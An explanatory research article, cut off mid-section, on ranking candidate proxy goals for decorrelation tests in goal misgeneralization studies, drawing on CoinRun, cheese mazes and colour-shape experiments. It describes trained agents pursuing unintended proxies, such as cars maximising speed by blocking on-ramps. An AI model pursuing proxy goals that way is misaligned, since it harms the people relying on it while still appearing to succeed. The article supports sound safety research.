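# Choosing which candidate proxy features to test first

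## Why suspected proxy goals have to be ranked before testing

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. It tends to start when some feature of the training environment coincides with success, so that an agent pursuing the feature scores about as well as one pursuing the intended goal. Investigators can find out which of the two an agent pursues by putting it in an environment where the two require different behavior. Each test takes work, though, and a rich training environment can contain more such features than investigators have time to test. They therefore have to decide which features to test first, ideally on better grounds than the order in which they thought of them.

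### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which trained agents to play CoinRun, an arcade-style video game with levels generated by a program. The agents were trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of the level, sees only the pixels on the screen, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random reachable spots, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end.

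The agent was rewarded only for collecting coins, so this was not reward misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing. The agent also still acted capably. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also have missed the coin, but Langosco and colleagues call that a capability failure. They reserve "goal misgeneralization" for an agent that gets little reward in the new environment while still acting capably, as though it were optimizing some other reward.

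*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tightens the definition by requiring that the agent also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. One agent in the paper had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included the penalties. Because it was good at following, it scored lower than the 0 or 1 it would usually have got by standing still or moving at random.

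### Why training behaviour leaves the goal open

On every CoinRun training level, running to the coin and running to the right-hand end are the same behaviour, so closer observation during training would not have revealed which goal the agent had learned. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals when the same behaviour is optimal for both under every training condition. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it, a training method that may return any fully capable agent may return one that pursues the wrong goal outside training.

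The lemma shows that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also assumes a training method that favors no capable agent over another, whereas real methods favor some. According to Shah and colleagues, which of several equally good solutions emerges depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns over others) and on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters. Those biases give an investigator some basis for ranking features. Without them, there would be no reason to suspect one perfectly correlated feature more than another.

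In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show the selection in a deliberately artificial experiment. They taught a small language model to respond as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone made the model respond as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to zero on B. The two sets held identical questions under different labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer the ones in B.

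An engineered failure like this cannot show how common natural ones are, but the accompanying mathematics is more useful for ranking. For a fixed set of policies whose weights training can adjust, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy scoring below the best shrinks toward zero, while among policies tied for best, any initial lead in weight keeps growing. Coin-seeking and right-running earn the same reward in CoinRun, so if the result carries over even loosely to an ordinary network, training will favor whichever behavior starts with an advantage.

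In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how far an observer can infer an agent's beliefs, rather than its goals, from its behaviour. They describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and could have learned either of two models of the patient. Both models predict the same results for both treatments in the population the AI knows, but they recommend opposite treatments when patients are also given a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which past observations do rule out a choice in the new environment. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstance was already common in the old data, but CoinRun training never included a coin in the middle of a level.

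### What a decorrelation test measures

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue and meant to reward in training. A *candidate* is a feature that someone has suggested the agent may be pursuing instead, such as the right-hand end of the level. The corresponding *proxy goal* is to pursue that feature, which earns similar reward to the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. A *decorrelation test*, such as moving the coin, runs the agent where the candidate and the intended goal require different behaviour, to see which one the agent follows.

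The size of a failure needs a unit, and *regret* supplies it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it for a policy π in a level θ as

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return, the total reward over an episode with later rewards counting slightly less. In words, it is the best achievable return minus the achieved return, both counted in intended reward. Leaving the discount aside, an agent that runs past a reachable coin and never touches it has a regret of 10 − 0 = 10. The same agent on a training level has a regret of 10 − 10 = 0, which is why training never corrected it.

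A *distinguishing situation* is one in which pursuing the proxy goal yields clearly less reward than pursuing the intended goal. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' formal version, a level counts as distinguishing if at least one policy that is perfect by the proxy goal falls more than a chosen amount short of the best intended return, even if other such policies reach that return or come close to it. For example, if the coin lies directly on the path to the right, an agent heading for the far end might jump over it or run into it, and running into it would look like success. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin and compared the real capture rate with that baseline.

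A candidate's *counterexample share*, written α, is the fraction of training situations that are distinguishing for that candidate. It was zero in Langosco and colleagues' basic set-up. Scattering coins in some of the training levels raises α, and it also made the failure rarer. The ambiguity in Friedl and colleagues' lemma corresponds roughly to α = 0.

A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the rewarded outcome in training, or the correct label when the network is a classifier. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract and use it, however predictive it is. A wall that fills a third of the image could be as predictive as a single odd pixel but much more available. A *screen* is a quick check that drops or demotes candidates before anyone builds a decorrelation test for them.

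### Why the suspects outnumber the tests

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not following it, but did not show what the agent was following instead. Langosco and colleagues had two explanations, that the agent was moving right or that it was heading for the tall wall where the coin used to lie. To separate them, they had to build another environment, in which the agent could pass through the end wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This decided between those two explanations, but someone looking at the same levels could propose other targets, such as the ground beyond the last obstacle or the point furthest from the start, which neither experiment was designed to isolate.

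Testing ten candidate proxies can take up to 55 comparisons: ten with the intended goal, and 45 among the candidates if the investigator also wants to know which one the agent follows. An environment that separates several candidates at once can reduce that number. Exhaustive testing is possible only where the features are easy to list. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did it in small mazes with objects in four colours and six shapes. That gives 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Swapping one coloured shape for another is one of the easiest changes to make to an environment, and most suspected proxies will be harder to isolate.

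*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows how much more a single test can involve. Langosco and colleagues had trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually took the gem, which suggested that they tracked colour and not shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The two yellows also differed slightly. The original test had therefore changed visibility along with colour and shape, so they rebuilt the environment to remove the difference.

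Ramanauskas and Şimşek then needed a baseline. An agent walking to the line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of runs as full preference. They also needed many agents, because preferences varied even among agents that differed only in the random seed of their training. Of 100 such agents, most preferred the gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it while others still chose the gem. After studying more than 1,000 agents and 10 million episodes, they attributed the behaviour largely to which of the image's red, green and blue channels an agent had happened to use to detect its target, which meant that "colour" had been too coarse a candidate.

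Compute was one constraint. A training run took about 40 GPU-hours in the original maze and 40 GPU-minutes in the rebuilt one, so training 100 agents would take 4,000 GPU-hours in the original or about 67 in the rebuilt one. Langosco and colleagues report roughly 30 GPU-hours for each of their own runs.

Someone who only wants to know what one trained agent pursues can skip the retraining. They still need the new environment, the baseline and the argument that nothing else changed, which take more human time than computing time. But a result from one agent applies only to that agent, so anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the training method has to test several agents.

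### What a ranking contains

Triage should produce an order of testing, a cut-off where the budget runs out, and a record of the candidates below the cut-off. The record is easy to neglect, but whoever decides about deployment should be able to see which candidates were not tested, because an agent that has passed four decorrelation tests may still be pursuing a fifth candidate.

Nobody appears to have published a complete procedure for ranking agents' possible goals in this way. Some of the steps can be taken from experiments on agents, but others have to come from shortcut learning (the study of classifiers that rely on incidental cues), statistics, and fault-finding in engineering. The origin of each step matters because a method that works for classifiers may not transfer to agents.

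Four criteria go into the order:

- A candidate deserves suspicion to the extent that it tracked reward in training, since a feature that often led the agent astray would have cost it reward.
- It deserves more if a network of this kind would readily learn it.
- Among equally likely candidates, the one whose pursuit would do the most harm should come first.
- A test that is cheap to build, and that resembles conditions the agent will really meet, should come before one that is expensive or contrived.

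Langosco and colleagues came close to stating the first two in 2022. They expected learned proxies to correlate with the intended goal on the training distribution, though not necessarily on the test distribution. They also expected proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they use features that are simpler or favoured by the network's biases, or because they are denser, meaning that they give the agent something to collect more often. In another of their environments, which illustrates density, an agent earned reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce and learned to gather keys, then kept gathering them in mazes where half the keys were useless.

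The experiments illustrate these expectations but do not compare one kind of proxy against another. Langosco and colleagues left the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn to future work. Brown and Young have since studied it using over 100 training sequences. In their mazes, shape tended to guide agents more strongly than colour, and goals from an early stage of training persisted through a later one. However, they used one network architecture and one seed per agent. Langosco and colleagues' agent, by contrast, favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time. A rule such as "networks go for colour" therefore can't be assumed to hold across environments, and an investigator has to estimate availability for the specific network and images being tested.

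## Stating the candidates so that they can be compared

Suspicions about an agent usually start when someone watches a few episodes and remarks that it seems to like corners, or bright things. An investigator can't measure how closely "likes bright things" tracked reward in training, because it isn't clear what to count. Before scoring a candidate, the investigator has to write down three things: a rule that computes the feature in any situation, the behaviour that pursuing the feature would produce, and at least one situation where the intended goal requires something else. There seems to be no published format for doing this with agents' goals. The closest examples are experiments whose designers had to define a proxy goal exactly in order to study it.

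### From a remark to an entry

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a maze in which a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. They wrote the suspected proxy as a separate reward function that gives one point the first time the mouse steps into that corner. They never trained an agent on this reward, but a program can evaluate it in any maze, and it can be used to predict behaviour. Because later rewards count slightly less, a mouse pursuing the corner takes a shortest path there. If the cheese is in the corner, that is also a shortest path to the cheese, so the mouse's path doesn't show which goal it is pursuing. When the cheese is elsewhere, the two goals usually lead to different paths.

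Mazes where walls cut off the cheese or the corner are exceptions. If the cheese is cut off, every policy gets zero reward and the maze is uninformative. If only the corner is cut off, any behaviour is compatible with pursuing the corner, including avoiding the cheese. The formal definition counts that maze as distinguishing, but it would make a poor decorrelation test, which needs a maze where the proxy goal requires specific behaviour.

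The corner rule also leaves open whether the mouse stays in the corner after it arrives or goes on to eat the cheese. In a second maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a dish as the proxy and ended the episode as soon as the mouse touched either the dish or the cheese. This made the mouse's first choice final, which makes the result easier to interpret.

The candidate "likes bright things" fails all three requirements. It has no rule, because "bright" could mean several things. In the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, each object's red, green and blue values are either 0 or 255. If brightness is the average of the three values, a white object scores 255, a yellow one 170, and a red or green one 85. If it means brightness as people see it, green is much brighter than red. If it means contrast with the background, a black object on a white floor is the brightest thing in the maze.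 There is no predicted behaviour either, because an agent that "likes" brightness might head for the brightest object, the nearest bright object or the palest stretch of floor. Without a rule and a prediction, there can be no distinguishing situation, because whatever the agent does in a new maze could be described as liking something bright.

A usable version would be "the agent heads for the object with the highest average channel value". For an agent trained to reach a white line, this predicts that it will choose a white gem over a yellow line, whereas an agent that pursued lines would choose the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave 512 such agents that choice, and only one strongly preferred the gem while still moving capably. This is evidence against the candidate for those agents, but the original remark was not specific enough to be tested this way.

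*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) similarly pairs each description of a suspected shortcut in a text classifier with a line of code that returns true or false for any input. For an agent that sees pixels, such a rule should run on the image the agent receives, which may be much coarser than the one on the investigator's screen. The predicted behaviour should be a rate where possible, such as the 80% of runs that counted as full preference in the simplified maze.

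### Merging entries that no test can split

Two candidates should share one entry in the ranking if they are present in the same situations and predict the same behaviour in every test the investigator has the resources to run. Keys and chests appear together in every maze of the key-gathering game, but they need separate entries because collecting keys and opening chests are different behaviours. Two features that lead an agent along the same path wherever both appear also need separate entries if one of them is missing from half the training levels, because their correlations with reward will have differed.

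In CoinRun, for example, the candidates might be moving right, reaching the end wall, and getting as far as possible from the start. The table compares their predictions pair by pair.

| Pair of candidates | Training levels | Coin moved | End wall passable | Start moved close to the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right / reach the end wall | same | same | differ | same |
| Move right / get far from the start | same | same | same | differ |
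| Reach the end wall / get far from the start | same | same | differ | differ |

Langosco and colleagues ran the tests with the moved coin and the passable wall, but the test with the moved start is hypothetical. Before the passable-wall test, all three candidates belong in one entry, because moving the coin separates them from the intended goal but not from each other. The passable wall separates "reach the end wall" from the other two candidates, which stay together. The agent's continuing through the wall was therefore equally good evidence for moving right and for getting far from the start. The merged entry should keep both descriptions, so that someone who can later move the start knows what to look for.

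Listing near-duplicates separately would put the same suspicion in the test queue twice. It can also make the scores meaningless, as a statistical problem in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) shows. Mini and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and Mini and colleagues tried to predict which from distances in the maze.

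The straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the top-right region were almost the same measurement. Taken alone, each had the expected effect, with greater distance making the network less likely to go for the cheese. But in a regression with four other distances, one had a coefficient of −2.52 and the other +0.28, as if increasing the second distance made the network more likely to go for the cheese. Each had a variance inflation factor of about 108, which means that the other five distances accounted for about 99% of its variation. Mini and colleagues treat a factor above 4 as a warning. They kept three distances whose signs stayed the same across 2,000 random splits of the data, and lost only 1.7 percentage points of accuracy.

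Those distances describe mazes, not goals, but candidate features present the same difficulty. If two features always vary together in the data, we can't tell from that data how much each one matters.

No test can distinguish two goals that call for the same behaviour in every situation, so they count as one candidate. For example, a goal that awards ten points for reaching the corner is equivalent to one that awards a single point. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this kind of ambiguity from the kind in which two goals coincide only in the situations encountered so far. Only the second kind gives a reason to keep looking for a test.

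### Colour, shape and colour channels

Entries can also be too coarse. "Follows colour, not shape" would be the natural entry for the best-documented case, in which an agent trained on a yellow line then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time (n = 102). Langosco and colleagues had placed the yellow line at random in each maze, so its position gave no clue to the reward. Their figure excludes occasions when the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

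The intended goal needs to be stated as carefully as the candidate. A reward for reaching yellow lines doesn't determine whether a red line or a yellow gem is the right substitute. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek, however, traced the choice largely to the colour channel each agent used to detect its target. Yellow is high in red and green and has no blue, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Training rewards all three equally.

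This would explain why many agents chose a green line over the gem when most had chosen the gem over a red line. If they had simply been following yellow, green should have attracted them no more than red. With a blue line, which shares no colour channel with yellow, some agents became worse at navigating.

The table shows what four more precise candidates predict. The two channel candidates assume that an agent takes the line if it can see both objects in its channel.

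| What the agent follows | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, as a single colour | gem | gem | no preference |
| Lines of any colour | red line | green line | no preference |
| Lines visible in the red channel | red line | gem | red line |
| Lines visible in the green channel | gem | green line | green line |

The original test offered a red line or a yellow gem, so following yellow and following the green channel predict the same choice. The two candidates would have tied in the ranking until somebody tested a green line.

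The results with textured backgrounds did not quite fit the channel explanation. If agents settled on a channel arbitrarily, a fair number should have used red and chosen the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the backgrounds were responsible, since their colours were unevenly spread across the channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. Those agents split roughly evenly when offered a red line or a green one, with many showing no strong preference.

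Ramanauskas and Şimşek then checked whether agents that preferred the green line to the red line also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as the channel explanation implies. Preference between the two lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56 in a regression across agents). That is good evidence that channels mattered, but they had expected a tighter fit.

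One agent, Agent-8894, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. None of the four candidates in the table predicts that order. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent had learned both shape and colour and gave more weight to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which left only the red channel to learn from. When offered a yellow line or a red gem, both visible in that channel, the agents should have chosen the line for its shape. Instead, the agents split about evenly, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

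Given two lines, agents trained this way chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, which is above the level for full preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents may have been avoiding the other line, perhaps because it looked like a wall. Yellow contains green, so the same tendency might have led some agents to avoid the yellow line, though this is a guess. An agent can make the same choice between two objects because it is drawn to one or because it is repelled by the other, so "avoids green" is worth considering as a candidate alongside "seeks red".

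"Shape" can be too coarse as well, because whether shape beats colour depends on the shape. In the mazes of Brown and Young, shape usually guided agents more than colour did, and an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. In the model that Brown and Young fitted to 298 agents, the strength of a feature's influence on later choices was 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Their red, green and blue objects also each used a single colour channel, so "colour" meant something narrower there than it did for the yellow line.

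Human categories such as colour and shape are convenient names for candidates, but a network may have divided up the image differently. Each entry should list the finer features that its name could cover. For "colour" in the original yellow gem test, the list would include the red channel, the green channel, the two together, the absence of blue, and contrast with the background. It would also include the exact shade, since the two yellows differed slightly, and a few stray yellow pixels that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found on the red line.

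Such a list could go on indefinitely, but under the merging rule, finer features can stay together as long as they predict the same behaviour in every condition the agent is likely to meet. For example, there is little to gain from separating "yellow" from "the green channel" if the agent will only ever choose between red lines and yellow gems, but the difference matters if it may also meet green objects.

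### Agents that pursue several features

Each entry so far assumes that the agent pursues one feature, but it may pursue several. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied agents in a simple environment that let the researchers specify some goals explicitly and not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues on a given occasion.

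For example, Mini and colleagues studied a network in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. Always guessing that it would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, and using the three stable distances raised the accuracy to 82.4%. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. If an agent were only trying to reach the cheese as soon as possible, only the number of steps would matter, so the network seems to have responded partly to how close the cheese looked.

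It is better to state how often the agent follows a candidate across a range of situations, along with anything suspected of changing that rate, as in "goes to the corner, more often when the cheese is far from the fork". With a yes-or-no entry such as "goes to the corner", an investigator who tested mazes with the cheese close to the fork might have ruled that candidate out, while one who put the cheese far away might have concluded that the network ignored cheese. A mixture of candidates needs its own entry only when someone suspects a particular trigger or has seen the agent follow a candidate part of the time.

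Mixtures also complicate the reading of a forced choice. Brown and Young summarise an agent's preferences by giving each object a score, v, and setting

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. As an illustration, if an agent chooses the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time, the gem's score is about 2.1 higher. The scores could be 2.1 and 0, or 7.1 and 5. If they are 7.1 and 5, the agent would also eagerly chase red lines when nothing yellow was in sight. A forced choice shows which candidate is stronger, but the weaker one may still be a goal. To find out, the investigator has to measure how often the agent goes for each object when the alternative is nothing.

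A single rule can sometimes express a mixture. For their version of the key-gathering game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a proxy goal worth 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η lies between 0 and 1. With η close to 0, the agent's goal would be almost entirely to collect keys, and with η close to 1, it would be close to the intended goal of opening chests. The predicted behaviour depends on η, but nobody knows its value for a trained agent. Even an agent whose only goal was to open chests would make some detours for keys, because opening a chest uses up a key.

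Abdel Sadek and colleagues found this proxy difficult to define, so they measured the average number of keys the agent was carrying instead. They used mazes with ten keys and three chests, where at most three keys are useful, so an agent carrying more than three was probably collecting too many. The count is cruder than the corner rule, but an investigator can compute it from any recorded episode, including those from training.

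## Measuring how closely each candidate tracked reward in training

Once each candidate has a rule and a predicted behaviour, an investigator can measure how often its proxy goal diverged from the intended goal in training, and how much reward pursuing the proxy goal lost in those cases. A score that combines the counterexample share α with the average loss per counterexample is better than the correlation between the feature and the reward, which is a poor guide to what training would have corrected.

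### What a correlation coefficient misses

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and it can be low even for a perfect proxy. Suppose an agent crosses a level from left to right in 100 equal steps and earns its only reward, for collecting a coin, on the last one. An agent that just headed right would earn the full reward, but the correlation between position and reward at each step is only 0.17, because position changes at every step while reward stays at zero until the end. Comparing whole episodes doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent collects the coin every time, its total reward never varies and the coefficient is undefined.

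A high coefficient can also mislead. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies agents trained on a reward that only approximates what the designers want. This is reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization, but the statistical problem is the same. The paper defines a correlated proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In its traffic simulator, average speed is a correlated proxy for short commuting times as long as the cars drive roughly as people do.

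A few autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps to a highway. Traffic on the highway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the penalty for commuting time rose to about 25 times its level under human-like driving. Proxy and true reward correlated under the base policy in all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, but the correlation broke down in each once an agent optimised the proxy. The correlation coefficient gives almost no weight to situations the base policy rarely visits, however much the two rewards differ there.

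The coefficient also combines how often a proxy fails with how much reward each failure loses. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues multiply the reward by 0.999 for each step of delay. If the cheese is 10 steps away, a mouse that goes straight to it earns 0.99. A mouse that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese on its 40th step earns 0.96, a loss of 0.03. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there loses all 0.99. The incentive to correct the mouse that stays is over 30 times as large, so the score needs to measure how often a proxy fails separately from how much reward each failure loses.

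### Which training levels count as counterexamples

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify each level by comparing the best policies for the intended and proxy goals. V(π, θ) is the return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and Ṽ(π, θ) is its return under the proxy goal.

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximises Ṽ(π, θ) also maximises V(π, θ).
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that maximises Ṽ(π, θ) has V(π, θ) < max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − C.

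The constant C is the smallest shortfall the investigator wants to count. If C is zero, every level falls into one class or the other. If C is 0.1, a level where pursuing the proxy goal leads to a shortfall of at most 0.05 belongs to neither class.

The definitions are deliberately one-sided because only a loss of intended reward can discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal always satisfies the intended goal, even if some ways of pursuing the intended goal would fail the proxy goal.

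To rank candidates, the investigator needs α, the share of training levels that are C-distinguishing, and d, the average loss in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not rank candidates, but the investigator can adapt the tools they built for their experiments. The investigator samples training levels, works out what an agent pursuing the candidate would do in each, and subtracts that agent's intended return from the best possible intended return.

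In a maze, a shortest-path algorithm finds the best possible return exactly. The game with keys and chests was harder, and the researchers' program had to compare 21,600 orders of collection for each level. Where no such solver exists, the highest return that any version of the agent has achieved in a level can be used as an estimate of the best possible return. This estimate tends to understate the loss where good play is rare. It worked badly with keys and chests because agents seldom achieved a high return in the levels that mattered.

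It makes more sense to estimate d from the behaviour written down for the candidate than from the worst policy the formal definition allows. If the entry doesn't specify whether the mouse stays in the corner, the investigator can calculate d both ways.

A quick rule is often good enough for estimating α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked whether the cheese was away from the corner. This overcounts slightly, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the mazes they generated as distinguishing, so a nominal share of 10% was closer to 9%.

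### Why rare counterexamples may not correct the agent

Even when α is above zero, an agent that pursues the proxy may lose too little reward for training to correct it. The first theorem in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper makes this precise. It assumes that returns are normalised to lie between 0 and 1, that every training level is either C-distinguishing or non-distinguishing, and that training may return any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one of those policies fully pursues the proxy goal. The proof constructs it:

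1. In each distinguishing level, choose behaviour that is perfect by the proxy goal but falls more than C short of the best intended return. The definition guarantees that there is some.
2. In every other level, choose any behaviour that is perfect by the proxy goal.
3. Combine these choices into one policy, which is possible because the policy can see which level it is in.
4. In the non-distinguishing levels, this policy loses nothing. In the distinguishing ones it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1.
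5. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α × 1. If α ≤ ε, that is within the tolerance.

If a share β of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, the same policy falls short by more than βC on average there, which matters for estimating harm.

Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, the theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but not how likely it is. A policy that pursues the intended goal perfectly is also within the tolerance, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model the biases that would favour one policy over the other. Langosco and colleagues treat a correlated proxy as necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralization. Models sometimes ignore features that correlate strongly with success.

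An agent isn't necessarily safe when α > ε either, because the proof assumes a loss of 1 in every counterexample. If the average loss d is smaller, the relevant comparison is between α × d and the tolerance ε. For example, if 2% of training levels are counterexamples and pursuing the proxy goal loses 0.8 in each, it lowers average return by 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. Training that stops within 0.05 of the optimum could leave that loss uncorrected. The table shows how the result changes with other values.

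| Counterexample share, α | Average loss, d | Cost in training, α × d | Within a tolerance of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 | yes |
| 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.048 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | no |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 | yes |

With α at 0.06, the theorem's condition no longer holds, but the proxy goal still reduces reward by too little for training to remove it. The last row could describe the mouse that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese. It meets counterexamples five times as often as the agent in the first row, but pursuing its proxy reduces its reward by less than a fifth as much.

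The tolerance is a simplification, since a real training run doesn't stop at a known distance from the optimum. An investigator can sometimes measure the finished agent's average shortfall in reward on training levels. If the shortfall is 0.01, the agent can't be fully pursuing a candidate that would reduce reward by 0.08, though it might pursue that candidate some of the time. A shortfall of 0.10 would do little to show that the agent is pursuing the candidate, because agents also lose reward by playing badly.

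### How many counterexamples were enough

Experiments give some idea of how large α has to be in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Langosco and colleagues had earlier varied how often CoinRun's coin appeared in a random place during training.

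| Environment | Proxy goal | Effect of counterexamples in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese usually in the corner | reach the corner | agents misgeneralized until about 10% |
| Maze with keys and chests | collect keys | agents misgeneralized until about 10% |
| Maze with cheese usually on a dish | reach the dish | agents were robust from about 1% |
| CoinRun | move right | 2% greatly improved behaviour |

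Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the failures were not just incompetence. The misgeneralizing agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and they scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels.

The CoinRun result is less clear-cut than the others. Some randomly placed coins must have been on the agent's way to the right, so the true share of counterexamples was probably a little below 2%. Randomising more coins helped further, so 2% did not fully remove the problem. Agents trained with no counterexamples missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so even they may not have ignored it completely.

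Results from the corner maze suggest that the share of counterexamples in training matters, not only their number. Training lasted 200 million steps, in rounds of 32,768 steps spread over 256 copies of the game. If each copy received a new maze every round, the agent saw about 1.5 million mazes. At α = 1%, about 15,000 of them would have had the cheese away from the corner, but agents still learned to go to the corner.

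Longer training helped in the dish maze, at least when counterexamples were not too rare. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, because more training should shrink the tolerance. With even fewer counterexamples, longer training helped less, and ordinary training still did not match most of the methods that seek out high-regret levels after 1,500 million steps.

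The threshold also depends on how the agent perceives the proxy. The network in the dish maze receives a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single grid for the dish, ordinary training became fairly robust even with very few counterexamples. Extra copies of the dish grid made training much more likely to fail. The copies made the dish easier for the network to detect, but α stayed the same because the rewards and the rule for placing the cheese did not change.

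The particular counterexamples an agent encounters also matter. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese could appear anywhere in a region at the top right, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

If the cheese is equally likely to be in any square of a 5×5 region, 96% of the mazes are counterexamples to the candidate "go to the corner square", so α is 96%. But the cheese is never far from the corner, so a mouse that goes there first loses very little. The agent may also have learned to go to the general area and then look for the cheese, in which case training would contain no counterexamples. An α of 96% for the corner square therefore doesn't rule out a location proxy, and the investigator should calculate α for the wider region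 too.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later ran a similar experiment in which the counterexamples placed the cheese only within a limited area around the corner. Agents given ordinary training did poorly on unrestricted mazes for every reported area size.

These results rule out a universal cut-off. A candidate with counterexamples in 2% of levels could be a minor worry in one environment and the agent's actual goal in another. The thresholds differ tenfold even among three mazes that one research group tested with the same kind of network and training algorithm. Using α × d to reorder the list is safer than using it to remove candidates. Candidates with no known counterexamples belong near the top, since training did not discourage the agent from pursuing them.

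### Counting what the agent experienced

The counts so far are based only on the training levels, but an agent's behaviour determines which parts of a level it sees. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how this can create a proxy that isn't in the environment itself. In one of the paper's mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. It earns 1 for the right goal and loses 1 for the wrong one.

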